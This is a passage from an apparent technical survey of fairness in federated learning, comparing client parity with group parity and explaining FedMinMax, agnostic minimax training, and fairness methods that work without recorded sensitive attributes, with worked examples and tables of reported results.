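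A person's client can be treated as an unreliable record of their group. If Hospital 3 stands for "older" and Hospital 1 for "younger", α is 0.4 and β is 0.2, so the factor 1 − α − β is 0.4. To keep the loss gap between older and younger patients below 0.05, the federation would have to keep the gap between these two hospitals below 0.02. When α + β = 1, the two clients have the same composition and, as Lamy and colleagues note of their setting, all information about the sensitive attribute is lost.

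Small gaps between clients are also hard to measure. Suppose group B makes up 20 per cent of the people at one client and 25 per cent at another. If the error is 5 per cent for group A and 25 per cent for group B, the clients' errors are 9 and 10 per cent. Each client would need about 6,600 test records for the one-point gap between them to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. The first client would need only about 100 test records to detect the 20-point gap between the groups, if it knew which records belonged to group B.

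### More than two groups

With more groups, client-level errors may not reveal a gap between groups even when the clients have very different compositions. For example, the model's error could be 5 per cent for group A, 10 per cent for group B and 25 per cent for group C.

| | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Client error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Client 2 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
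| Client 3 | 45% | 40% | 15% | 10% |

All three clients have the same error, even though group B's share varies by 40 points, because each client has three times as many people from group A as from group C. Group A's error is 5 points lower than group B's and group C's is 15 points higher, so the two differences cancel out. A fourth client with shares of 20, 40 and 40 per cent for groups A, B and C would have an error of 15 per cent, and the disparity between groups would then show up in the client errors.

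The general condition concerns the rank of the composition matrix P. The rank is the largest number of clients whose compositions are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, even with negative weights. In the table, Client 3's composition is the average of the other two, so the rank is 2. Adding the fourth client raises it to 3.

On the assumption that each group's data look alike everywhere, client parity forces group parity only if the rank equals the number of groups. To see why, suppose every client has the same loss c. Then

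Σ_a P_{a,k} · r_a = c for every client k

Each client's shares sum to one, so setting every r_a equal to c solves these equations. This is the only solution if the rank equals the number of groups. If the rank is lower, there are others, and all of them give the groups unequal losses. A given model family may be unable to produce those losses, but client parity does not rule them out.

The rank cannot exceed the number of clients, so a federation needs at least as many clients as groups for client parity to guarantee equal results across groups. For FairFedMed, Li and colleagues divided 16,681 patients of a Massachusetts eye hospital into three simulated sites. Three sites could be enough for the three racial groups in the data (Asian, Black and White), but not for the six groups formed by combining race and sex. The FairFedMed chest X-ray data have only two sites, so client parity could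 not guarantee equal results for three racial groups.

Full rank is not a strong guarantee either. Li and colleagues made the patient mix only slightly different across their eye-hospital sites, partly because most patients were White, non-Hispanic and English-speaking. With such similar mixes, small differences in performance between sites could again correspond to large differences between groups.

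### Which group mixtures the adversary can reach

Client parity requires equal losses across clients. Agnostic training instead aims to minimise the largest client loss, so it could in principle protect the worst-served group without equalising losses. Papadaki and colleagues derive the conditions under which it does so in their Lemma 1.

They start from the group weights that any client weights λ imply:

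μ_a = Σ_k P_{a,k} · λ_k

Substituting the group losses into the agnostic objective and changing the order of the sums gives

Σ_k λ_k · L_k(w) = Σ_k λ_k · Σ_a P_{a,k} · r_a(w) = Σ_a μ_a · r_a(w)

An adversary that chooses client weights therefore also chooses group weights, but only those that some mixture of clients can produce. Minimax client fairness is minimax group fairness with the adversary restricted to these weights. In the three-hospital example, the adversary can give older patients any weight from 0.2 to 0.6, whereas full minimax group fairness would allow any weight from 0 to 1.

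A hypothetical dosing problem shows when the restriction matters. Younger patients do best on a standard dose and older patients on one unit more, but the model must recommend the same extra amount q for everyone. The loss is the squared distance from the best dose, which is q² for younger patients and (1 − q)² for older ones. If older patients have weight μ in the average loss, the best q is μ.

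| Training | Possible weights for older patients | Weight at the solution | Loss, younger | Loss, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, three hospitals | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Agnostic, three hospitals | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Agnostic, Hospitals 1 and 2 only | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Agnostic, three hospitals with 30% older patients each | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
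| Minimax over groups | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With all three hospitals, the adversary can put a weight of 0.5 on older patients, which is also what it would choose if it could set the group weights freely. Agnostic training then gives the same model as minimax group fairness, even though it doesn't use patients' ages. Without Hospital 3, the adversary can put a weight of at most 0.4 on older patients, and they still have the higher loss.

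If every hospital has the same share of older patients, the adversary cannot change that share by reweighting the hospitals. Agnostic training then has the same objective as training on the pooled data, and experiments by Papadaki and colleagues support this.

The two notions always share the same objective when each group has a client of its own, such as one hospital with only younger patients and another with only older ones, because the adversary can then produce any group mixture by weighting those two hospitals. The table shows that they can also share it with less separation, but whether they do depends on the losses as well as the composition. Suppose younger patients' outcomes were certain and older patients' outcomes were like coin flips, as in the earlier example with a constant label. Minimax group fairness would put all the weight on older patients, and the adversary could do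 that only if some hospital had no younger patients.

The lemma as printed also omits the condition that the weighting at the solution must have only one best model. Suppose every hospital has equal numbers of younger and older patients, and the loss is the distance from the right dose rather than the squared distance. Every q from 0 to 1 then gives every hospital a loss of 0.5, the lowest possible. Setting q = 0 therefore satisfies minimax client fairness, even though the dose is exactly right for younger patients and one unit too low for older ones. Squared loss avoids this problem because each mixture has a single best dose.

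The derivation is the same whichever attribute defines the groups, so in a single training run the adversary can have a lot of freedom to reweight groups defined by one attribute and almost none for another. At the Mount Sinai hospitals described earlier, shifting weight between Brooklyn and Queens could change the influence of Black patients considerably, but shifting it between Brooklyn and Morningside would hardly change the influence of women, whose shares at those two hospitals were almost equal. Men and women use the same hospitals in most places, so client weights are generally a poor way to protect either sex.

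### Equal influence for clients and for groups

Contribution fairness, in the sense of equal client weights, does not constrain the losses. It could still help a sensitive group by giving it more influence on the model, depending on how the group's members are distributed across clients.

Suppose ten clients have equal weights. Group B makes up 90 per cent of one client and 5 per cent of each of the other nine. Its weight in the model is

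(0.90 + 9 · 0.05) / 10 = 0.135

When all clients count equally, group B has 13.5 per cent of the weight, even though it dominates one client. To give group B half of the weight, the server would have to give that client 53 per cent of the total, far more than an equal share.

Compared with FedAvg, equal weights can help or harm the group, depending on how much data that client holds:

| Share of all records held by the client that is 90% group B | Group B's weight under FedAvg | Group B's weight with equal client weights |
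|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 13.5% |

Taik and colleagues warn that weighting clients by data size suppresses minority contributions. The first row supports this warning for a minority concentrated in a small client. If the minority is concentrated in a large hospital, switching to equal weights more than halves its influence. If it is spread evenly over all clients, the weights make no difference.

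Even giving a group more influence would not guarantee equal results. In the dosing example, equal weights for the two groups equalise their losses only because those losses mirror each other. If one group's outcomes are harder to predict, its loss can stay higher even when it has most of the weight.

### Does group fairness imply client fairness?

In the other direction, the argument works as long as each group's data look alike at every client. If every group has the same loss c, then for any client

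L_k = Σ_a P_{a,k} · c = c

because the client's shares sum to one. No rank condition is necessary, and there can be any number of groups and clients. Approximate equality carries over too. A client's loss is an average of the group losses, so two clients can never differ by more than the best-served and worst-served groups do. Under this assumption, group parity is the stronger of the two requirements.

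The implication fails without the assumption. Suppose two clients each have 800 people from group A and 200 from group B. The model's error is 5 per cent for both groups at the first client and 20 per cent for both at the second, perhaps because that hospital has older scanners.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Client 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Both clients | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

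The groups have equal errors overall and at each client, but people at the second client get four times as many wrong predictions. An audit by sex, race or age would not detect this difference. A federation that aims for both kinds of fairness therefore has to measure both.

### When the same group differs between clients

Most of these results assume that each group's data have the same distribution at every client. Papadaki and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in both of their papers. Without it, parity between clients can coexist with a gap between groups, even if the composition matrix has full rank.

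| | Share of group B | Error, group A | Error, group B | Client error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 20% | 5% | 25% | 9% |
| Client 2 | 60% | 3% | 13% | 9% |

These two clients have very different compositions, so if each group had the same error rate at both clients, equal client errors would force equal group errors. Here, group B has the higher error rate at both clients. Client 2 has more members of group B, which would make its error 6 points higher than Client 1's, but its error rate is lower for each group, which offsets those 6 points and makes the two clients' errors equal.

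The general identity has a term for each effect. Let g_k = r_{B,k} − r_{A,k} be the group gap at client k, and let p̄ be the average of p_1 and p_2. Then

L_1 − L_2 = (p_1 − p_2) · (g_1 + g_2) / 2 + (1 − p̄) · (r_{A,1} − r_{A,2}) + p̄ · (r_{B,1} − r_{B,2})

The part with g_1 and g_2 comes from composition, and the rest comes from differences between clients within the same group. In the example, the composition part is −0.4 · 15 = −6 points, and the rest is 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 12 = 6 points. If each group's data look alike at both clients, the within-group differences are zero and the expression reduces to the earlier identity.

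There is good evidence that such differences are common. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, trained models to predict whether people in a US state earned more than $50,000, and tested each model on all the other states. Accuracy varied substantially between states, and so did the gap between the rates at which the model predicted a high income for different races. Different racial compositions could explain the variation in accuracy but not in the gap, because a fixed model would give each race the same rate everywhere if the data for each race looked alike in every state. Even models adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in one state could violate it in another.

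The same study found much less change over time. The racial gap of a model trained on national data from 2014 stayed almost constant on data up to 2018. A federation that checks its group losses may therefore be able to rely on them for a few years, but it should be cautious about applying one client's results to another.

Medical data give further reasons for doubt. Death rates differ between the Mount Sinai hospitals, and hospitals take X-rays in different ways, so images of similar patients can look different. For the chest X-ray part of FairFedMed, Li and colleagues sampled the two sites so that 40.5 per cent of the images at each showed disease, to keep unequal disease rates from distorting the comparison, but a working federation cannot choose its patients this way.

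Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, avoid the assumption by allowing each group's features to follow a different distribution at each client. In one of their numerical examples, the feature that predicts a positive outcome is on average 2 units higher for one group at the first client and 2 units lower for the same group at the second, so a single loss for that group could not describe both clients.

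### Inferring group losses from client losses

A server that knows each client's loss and composition could try to infer the group losses. The three hospitals have losses of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.38, and older patients make up 20, 40 and 60 per cent of their patients. Plotted against the share of older patients, the losses lie on a straight line. Extending the line to a hospital with no older patients gives a loss of 0.20, and extending it to one with only older patients gives 0.50, which are the true group losses.

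Statisticians call this method ecological regression. It requires enough variation in composition, as the rank condition does. With many clients, it can tolerate some variation in how each group fares from client to client. Kuriwaki and McCartan prove that it recovers the average group results if a group's results in a place do not depend systematically on that place's composition or size. Random differences between places then average out, but three hospitals are too few for this to be reliable.

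Their example of the 1968 US presidential election shows what happens when results do depend on composition. George Wallace ran as a segregationist, and only 0.3 per cent of Black voters in a survey across the former Confederate states reported voting for him. Yet in North Carolina he did best in counties with more Black residents, and extrapolating from those county results would suggest that Black voters preferred him. His support among white voters was higher where more Black people lived. In neighbouring South Carolina, he tended to do worse in counties with more Black residents.

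The same could happen in a federation if hospitals with many older patients also had worse equipment. The model might do equally badly on patients of all ages there, and someone relying on the line would wrongly attribute the extra loss to age.

Elzayn and colleagues' more cautious method requires only the direction of the differences. Suppose older patients do worse on average than younger ones at the same hospital, and patients of the same age tend to do worse at hospitals with more older patients. The slope of the line, 0.30, then overstates the gap between the groups. Assigning every patient their hospital's average loss gives group losses of 0.308 and 0.282, and the difference, 0.026, is a lower limit on the gap. The hospitals' losses and compositions would therefore let the server place the gap only between about 0.03 and 0.30.

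Even this requires evidence about the directions. When Elzayn and colleagues used the method to compare Covid-19 vaccination rates among Democrats and Republicans, they checked the directions against about a million individual health records linked to voter registrations. For hospitals that record their patients' ages, it is easier to assemble the group losses directly, as described earlier.

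## Minimax fairness with sensitive groups in place of clients

If weighting clients cannot produce the mixture of groups that would protect the worst-served group, the server can weight the groups directly. Mohri and colleagues proposed this under the name "good-intent fairness". Each sensitive group becomes a domain, and training minimises the largest loss on any domain:

minimise over w: max_a r_a(w)

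Here r_a is the group loss defined earlier, so this is minimax group fairness. Outside federated learning, researchers call it group distributionally robust optimization. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) pursues the same objective under a privacy requirement.

Mohri and colleagues state that the minimax objective counteracts bias from the training procedure but not bias in the data, a limit that fits the name "good intent". The first kind arises when an image classifier trained mostly on pictures of people of certain races fits those pictures too closely and does worse on others. The second arises when women in a salary data set earn less than equally educated men because of discrimination, and an accurate model will reproduce that difference.

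The same could happen in the three-hospital example. Suppose doctors referred older patients to specialist care less often than those patients needed, and the hospitals treat past referrals as the true outcome. Giving older patients more weight would then make the model better at predicting who was referred, including the doctors' mistakes. No choice of group weights can correct those mistakes, because the loss measures agreement with the records.

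### How FedMinMax works

In a federation, the members of a group are usually spread over many clients, and most clients hold several groups. Papadaki and colleagues designed FedMinMax for this situation. The server keeps a weight μ_a for each group, which starts at the group's share of all records, n_a / n. Each round has five steps:

1. The server computes an importance weight for each group, b_a = μ_a / (n_a / n), and sends these weights to every client with the current model.
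2. Each client multiplies the loss of every record by the importance weight of that person's group, and takes one gradient step on all its data.
3. It returns its new parameters and the received model's unweighted average loss on each group it holds.
4. The server averages the parameters by data size, as in FedAvg, and combines the clients' reports into the group losses r_a.
5. It adds a multiple of r_a to each μ_a, then replaces the result with the nearest weights that are non-negative and sum to one.

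The final model is the average of the models from all rounds.

In the three-hospital example, younger and older patients start with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so both importance weights are 1 and the first step is an ordinary one. If the group losses are 0.2 and 0.5 and the step size for the weights is 0.5, the server adds half of each loss to that group's weight to get 0.8 and 0.55, then subtracts 0.175 from both to get 0.625 and 0.375. In the next round, each younger patient's record counts 0.89 times and each older patient's 1.25 times.

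Hospital 3, where most patients are older, now has 11.1 per cent of the total weight instead of 10, and Hospital 1 has 57.9 per cent instead of 60. If all three hospitals had the same age mix, their shares would not change, but the weight of older patients would still rise. Agnostic training could not raise that weight in this case, because it only reweights hospitals.

The server needs the number of people in each group and the loss on each group, which clients do not reveal under FedAvg. But it needs only the totals across clients, so encryption that reveals only sums could hide the figures of individual hospitals.

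### The same model as central training

Papadaki and colleagues prove that FedMinMax produces exactly the model that a central computer would get by running the same method on the pooled data. The averaged client objective is

Σ_k (n_k / n) · Σ_a (n_{a,k} / n_k) · b_a · r_{a,k} = Σ_a b_a · (n_a / n) · Σ_k (n_{a,k} / n_a) · r_{a,k} = Σ_a μ_a · r_a

The clients together minimise the left side, and the central computer minimises the right side. The gradients of the two sides are equal, so a step from the same parameters gives the same new parameters. The group losses are also equal, so the server makes the same change to the weights. The two methods therefore stay identical in every round if they start from the same model and use the same step sizes.

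The proof requires every client to take part in every round and to take exactly one step on all its data. As with FedAvg, several local steps would make the match only approximate. FedMinMax therefore needs communication after every step, like Stochastic-AFL. This would be practical for a few hospitals but not for millions of phones. The proof does not require a group's data to have the same distribution at every client, although the paper assumes this elsewhere.

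Matching central training is useful only if central training works. Papadaki and colleagues base their convergence argument on an existing theorem about a solver that finds a nearly optimal model for any given weights, and they treat a single gradient step as such a solver. Assuming that one step is enough is a strong assumption for a neural network, so the support for using FedMinMax with neural networks is mainly experimental.

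### Tests with 40 clients

Papadaki and colleagues compared FedMinMax with four other methods in simulated federations of 40 clients. They divided the data in three ways: every client held all groups in the same proportions, every client held some of the groups, or every client held only one. The table gives the worst group's test loss under each method. Lower is better, and losses are comparable only within a data set.

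| Data and groups | Groups at each client | FedAvg | q-FedAvg | TERM | Agnostic | FedMinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex and income | All | 1.121 | 1.100 | 0.725 | 1.096 | 0.453 |
| | Some | 1.226 | 1.239 | 0.690 | 1.285 | 0.452 |
| | One | 1.230 | 1.117 | 0.693 | 0.452 | 0.453 |
| Fashion-MNIST, by type of clothing | All | 0.492 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.494 | 0.307 |
| | Some | 0.464 | 0.453 | 0.439 | 0.425 | 0.310 |
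| | One | 0.463 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.307 | 0.309 |
| US employment, by race and job status | All | 0.486 | 0.451 | 0.431 | 0.470 | 0.383 |
| | Some | 0.548 | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.529 | 0.385 |
| | One | 0.596 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.386 | 0.384 |
| US employment, by race only | All | 0.556 | 0.554 | 0.553 | 0.555 | 0.545 |
| | Some | 0.564 | 0.561 | 0.559 | 0.563 | 0.546 |
| | One | 0.575 | 0.571 | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.546 |

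FedMinMax gave almost the same result however the groups were divided among clients, and it stayed within 0.004 of the central version. Agnostic training matched it only when each client held a single group, as the theory predicts. The final weights explain the difference. On Fashion-MNIST, FedMinMax gave shirts, the worst-performing type, a weight of 0.37 to 0.38 in all three settings. Agnostic training gave them a weight of 0.10 when every client held all types, 0.17 when each client held half of them, and 0.38 when each client held one.

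In the middle setting for Adult, half of the clients held only men and half only women. An adversary that weights these clients can shift weight between the sexes but not between income levels. It raised the total weight of men from 0.69 to 0.73, although women earning more than $50,000 had by far the highest loss. Their loss was 1.285, even higher than under FedAvg. The other three groups also had slightly higher losses than under FedAvg, so the weights may not fully explain the increase. Still, the case shows that protecting the sex with the higher loss does not necessarily protect the people with the highest loss within either sex.

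### How demographic the groups were

Most of the "sensitive groups" in these tests are defined at least partly by what the model has to predict, rather than by demographics alone. On Fashion-MNIST, they are the types of clothing that the model has to recognise. On Adult and in the first employment test, they combine sex or race with the outcome to be predicted. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better predictions for a neglected outcome, regardless of people's sex or race.

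The Adult results with all groups at every client allow us to separate the two effects:

| | FedAvg | FedMinMax |
|---|---|---|
| Men earning up to $50,000 | 0.255 | 0.414 |
| Women earning up to $50,000 | 0.081 | 0.415 |
| Men earning over $50,000 | 0.697 | 0.453 |
| Women earning over $50,000 | 1.121 | 0.347 |

Under FedAvg, predictions were much worse for high earners of both sexes than for low earners. FedMinMax mostly corrected this, but it made predictions for low earners much worse. It also narrowed the gap between men and women with the same outcome, from 0.174 to almost nothing among low earners and from 0.424 to 0.106 among high earners, where it changed direction.

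The race-only employment test provides the cleanest demographic evidence, and it shows a modest improvement. The group with the highest loss was one of the census categories for American Indians and Alaska Natives. When every client had data from all races, FedMinMax lowered this group's loss to 0.545, from 0.556 under FedAvg. People of two or more races had the lowest loss, 0.363 under both methods, so the gap between the two groups shrank only from 0.193 to 0.182. The central version did no better, so federation was not what limited the improvement. Papadaki and colleagues used logistic regression for this test, and a more flexible model might have allowed a larger improvement.

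Medical data sets with recorded demographics, such as the FairFedMed images of Li and colleagues, would test minimax fairness for sensitive groups more directly than data sets grouped by type of clothing.

### One weight per group or one per group and client

FedMinMax gives older patients the same weight at every hospital. The adversary could instead choose a separate weight for each hospital's older patients, as the earlier method G-DRFA does. Papadaki and colleagues built this variant of FedMinMax and compared it with the original on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They again treated the classes as groups. The table gives the worst group's loss.

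| Clients | Classes at each client | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | 0.358 | 0.352 |
| 10 | Half | 0.353 | 0.351 |
| 40 | All | 0.381 | 0.351 |
| 40 | Half | 0.378 | 0.351 |
| 40 | One | 0.352 | 0.351 |

Forty clients that each hold all ten classes have 400 separate weights, and each weight depends on at most 125 photographs. Some of those small sets will have a high loss by chance, and the adversary will give them more weight. A shared weight depends on up to 5,000 photographs, so its average loss is about six times less noisy. When each client holds only one class, each class is split over four clients and the difference almost disappears.

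The design of the comparison, however, favours shared weights. Papadaki and colleagues divided each class of a single data set among the clients, so photographs of cats looked alike at every client and separate weights had no real differences to adapt to. If one hospital has older scanners, a model may perform badly on its older patients but well on older patients elsewhere, and a shared weight would average over that difference.

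Yashwanth, Bulusu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization*, choose separate weights on purpose. Each client k keeps its own group weights μ_{a,k} and never sends them to the server. The objective is

minimise over w: (1/K) · Σ_k max over μ_k of Σ_a μ_{a,k} · r_{a,k}(w)

Each client weights only the groups it holds, and its weights must stay within a set chi-squared distance of equal weights. This protects the worst-served group at each client and averages the results, whereas FedMinMax protects the group that does worst across the whole federation. Clients also disclose less, since they send only model parameters.

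The experiment used handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model had to distinguish low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). In the training data, 80 per cent of the low digits were red and 80 per cent of the high ones were green, so the model could do fairly well using only colour. In the test data, colour was unrelated to the correct answer. The four groups were the combinations of colour and correct answer. Ten clients held the data.

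| Training | Accuracy on the worst group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% | 53.0% |
| Shared weights | 52.2% | 57.2% |
| Separate weights | 72.4% | 75.6% |

This seems to contradict the CIFAR-10 result, but the conditions differ. Each rare combination had about 6,000 training images, or roughly 600 per client, so the separate weights were less noisy. The shared version was also barely better than guessing, even though it had the group labels. That may reflect poor training rather than a weakness of shared weights, since FedMinMax should do as well as central training on the same task. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when only some clients take part. Yashwanth and colleagues require all of them in every round because a client returning after an absence would hold weights suited to an outdated model.

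A compromise is to keep one weight per group but let the adversary also shift the distribution within each group. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) does this to account for small samples and changes in local conditions. In its experiments, methods that handled only one kind of uncertainty, between groups or within them, often failed to protect the worst group. In a federation, this approach might help when patients of the same age differ between hospitals, without requiring a separate weight for every hospital.

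### The worst loss or equal losses

Minimax group fairness does not require the groups to have equal losses. An artificial data set from the FedMinMax paper is simple enough that we can calculate the results of aiming for minimax fairness and of aiming for equal losses. It has two groups of equal size and one feature, which is low or high with equal probability. In the first group, the chance of a positive outcome is 0.3 when the feature is low and 0.6 when it is high. In the second group, the chances are 0.1 and 0.9, so outcomes are easier to predict. The model is not given a person's group, and the loss is the squared error of its predicted probabilities, summed over both outcomes.

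| Aim | Prediction if low | Prediction if high | Loss, harder group | Loss, easier group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.483 | 0.213 |
| Minimax | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.310 |
| Equal losses | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.488 | 0.488 |

The measured losses were close to these values, at 0.487 and 0.214 for FedAvg and 0.451 and 0.310 for FedMinMax. The last row gives the lowest equal losses that any such model can reach. To reach them, the model has to ignore most of the information in the feature, which leaves both groups worse off than under minimax. That harm to both groups is the best argument against requiring equal losses.

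Papadaki and colleagues describe minimax fairness as avoiding unnecessary harm. Minimising the largest loss does not guarantee this by itself, because two models can have the same largest loss while one is worse for every other group. FedMinMax's objective therefore requires every group weight to stay above a small minimum, so the losses of better-served groups still count a little. In the experiments, no reported weight was below 0.001.

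But "unnecessary" is a weak condition, because it rules out a model only if another would help some group without hurting any. The model with the lowest average loss also meets it. In the example, minimax lowers the harder group's loss by 0.033 but raises the easier group's by 0.097, and the average loss rises. The harder group gets the lowest loss any model could give it, while the easier group's loss is far above its minimum of 0.18. On Fashion-MNIST, the loss on shirts fell from 0.492 to 0.307, but the loss on trousers rose from 0.046 to 0.191, and the average over the ten types rose from 0.170 to 0.218. Whether such an exchange is fair depends on what the losses mean for the people affected.

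Large gaps can also remain, as they did between races in the employment test. As with clients, the objective does not distinguish a group whose outcomes are hard to predict from one that better data would help. The older patients in the three-hospital example might accept a higher loss but object to receiving fewer places than younger patients with the same needs. Addressing that complaint requires parity constraints, because it concerns decisions rather than loss.

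### Groups that nobody has recorded

All these methods need to know each person's group. Hospital records often lack race or religion, and privacy law can restrict collecting them. In 2019, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* listed fairness without access to sensitive attributes as a key area for research, and suggested that fairness in this setting might mean equal access to effective models.

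In *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*, Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024) protect every group that makes up at least a chosen share ρ of the population. Training minimises the average loss of the fraction ρ of all records with the highest losses, whichever client holds them. No group of that size or larger can have a higher average loss than these records. With ρ = 0.3, the guarantee would cover older patients in the three-hospital example without anyone recording their age. It would cover the patients of a clinic with a tenth of the records only if ρ were 0.1 or less.

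This is again the agnostic game, but with individual records in place of clients or groups. The adversary can weight any record, up to a limit of 1/ρ times its normal weight. A threshold c makes the problem easier to solve:

minimise over w and c: (1 − ε) · [c + (1/ρ) · mean of max(0, ℓ_i − c)] + ε · mean of ℓ_i

Here ℓ_i is the loss on record i. Suppose ten patients have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5, and ρ is 0.2. With the threshold c at 0.5, two losses exceed it, by 0.4 and 1.0. The average excess over all ten patients is 0.14. Dividing this by ρ and adding c gives 1.2, which is the average of the two highest losses. ε sets the weight on the overall average loss. With ε = 1, the objective is the same as FedAvg's, and a small positive ε prevents needless harm to people whose losses are below the threshold.

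The threshold also suits federated training, since all clients can share it. In the 2022 workshop version, *Federated Fairness without Access to Demographics*, Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues had each client report the share of its records above the threshold. The server raised c if the overall share was above ρ and lowered c if the share was below ρ. In the 2024 version, clients update c together with the model, and the server averages both. Either way, a hospital with many poor predictions can supply most of the worst-served records. If every hospital protected its own worst fraction ρ instead, the overall guarantee would be weaker.

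Papadaki and colleagues tested the 2024 method on several data sets, including one for predicting deaths at 11 hospitals. On the worst-served records, it did as well as centralized methods and usually better than FedAvg or agnostic training, though those two had lower average losses when ρ was small. For small ρ, taking 5 or 10 local steps per round instead of one raised the loss on the worst-served records.

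### What a small minimum size costs

A smaller ρ protects smaller groups, but the adversary may select people after seeing their outcomes. It can therefore assemble a "group" of everyone whose outcome was unexpected. Suppose 80 per cent of patients have a positive outcome and nothing in the records tells them apart, so that the model must give everyone the same probability. With cross-entropy loss and ε close to zero, the best prediction depends on ρ:

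| Minimum group size ρ | Best prediction |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 or less | 0.50 |

When ρ is 0.4 or less, people with the rarer outcome can make up at least half of the worst-served group, and the safest prediction is to give both outcomes equal probability. Papadaki and colleagues note that, in general, there is a critical group size below which the objective favours a model that gives every answer the same probability. In this example, protecting an unknown group even as large as the older patients would make the model useless.

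Something similar seems to have happened in their comparison with FedMinMax on the US employment data. They trained FedMinMax with three known racial groups (Black, White and other), then measured every model on the worst-served 10 and 30 per cent of test records.

| | Loss, worst 10% | Loss, worst 30% |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 1.768 | 1.037 |
| FedMinMax | 1.593 | 1.176 |
| Unknown groups, ρ = 0.1 | 0.713 | 0.698 |
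| Unknown groups, ρ = 0.3 | 0.724 | 0.695 |
| Always predicting 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Papadaki and colleagues conclude that preparing for unknown groups does less harm than preparing for the wrong ones. That conclusion is less impressive given the last row, which follows from the definition of the loss and shows that a model that ignored the data would have beaten all the others by this measure. On average, the new method's predictions for the worst-served 30 per cent were no better than coin flips.

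The worst-served records were not a racial group either. In a test with ρ = 0.1, the racial make-up of the worst-served tenth was close to that of the whole test set:

| | Worst-served tenth | All test records |
|---|---|---|
| White | 63.5% | 61.3% |
| Black | 5.5% | 4.8% |
| Other | 31.0% | 33.9% |
| Unemployed | 77.0% | 54.6% |

These people differed from the others in their job status, which is the outcome the model was meant to predict. The guarantee still holds for every racial group above the minimum size, but the model loses much of its accuracy to protect people who have little in common except that it misclassified them. If a federation's members know which groups they want to protect and can lawfully record them, FedMinMax can protect those groups with less loss of accuracy.

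## Adding demographic parity and equalized odds to federated training

A model can wrongly refuse a loan or wrongly grant one, and the usual losses count both as errors. Two groups can therefore have the same error while one gets far more loans.

### Equal error, unequal approval

Suppose a bank receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and 50 applicants in each group would repay. Model X treats the groups differently, and Model Y treats them alike.

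| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X, group A | 50 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Model X, group B | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Model Y, either group | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

Both models misclassify 20 people in each group. But Model X approves 70 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B, and its false positive rates are 40 per cent for group A and zero for group B. Model X therefore violates both demographic parity and equalized odds, while Model Y satisfies both.

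The error adds the two kinds of mistake together, whereas the approval rate depends on the difference between them:

approval rate = share who would repay + share wrongly approved − share wrongly refused

For Model X this gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0 = 0.7 for group A and 0.5 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.3 for group B. The two models would also have equal cross-entropy if both gave a probability of 0.9 to everyone they approve and 0.1 to everyone they refuse. Since the losses are the same for both groups, they are also the same for any mixture of the groups. Neither minimax client fairness nor minimax group fairness favors Model Y, so a federation that wants equal decision rates must require them separately.

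### An adversary that weights records

Du, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-aware Agnostic Federated Learning*, combine the agnostic game with demographic parity. They consider client weights too coarse, because people at one client differ and similar people appear at several clients. Their adversary weights each record by its features x:

θ(x) = Σ_m α_m · K_m(x), where K_m(x) = exp(−‖x − b_m‖² / (2σ²))

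Each b_m is a point in the space of features. The kernel K_m is a function that equals 1 at b_m and falls with distance from it. With σ = 1, it is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.14 at a distance of 2. The adversary chooses each α_m between zero and a cap, and the weights must average 1 over all records. Raising α_m gives more weight to records near b_m, whichever client holds them.

If each kernel instead equals 1 for one client's records and 0 for all others, this becomes client-level agnostic learning. Each record at client k then has weight λ_k · n / n_k. (The paper prints the fraction upside down.)

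The method assumes that people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome everywhere, so it cannot represent a hospital where patients die more often than patients with identical records elsewhere.

### Parity for an unknown population

A model that satisfies demographic parity on its training data may not satisfy it on other data, as Ding and colleagues found between US states. Suppose half of the men and half of the women in the training data work for private firms. Among these employees, a model predicts a high income for 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. Among everyone else, the figures are reversed, so both overall rates are 30 per cent. In a population where 80 per cent of each sex work outside private firms, the rates would be 24 per cent for men and 36 per cent for women.

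Du and colleagues therefore apply the adversary's weights to the parity constraint as well as to the loss. Counts of yes-or-no predictions are hard to optimise, so they use a substitute:

| (1/n) · Σ_i (s_i − s̄) · θ(x_i) · d(x_i) | ≤ τ

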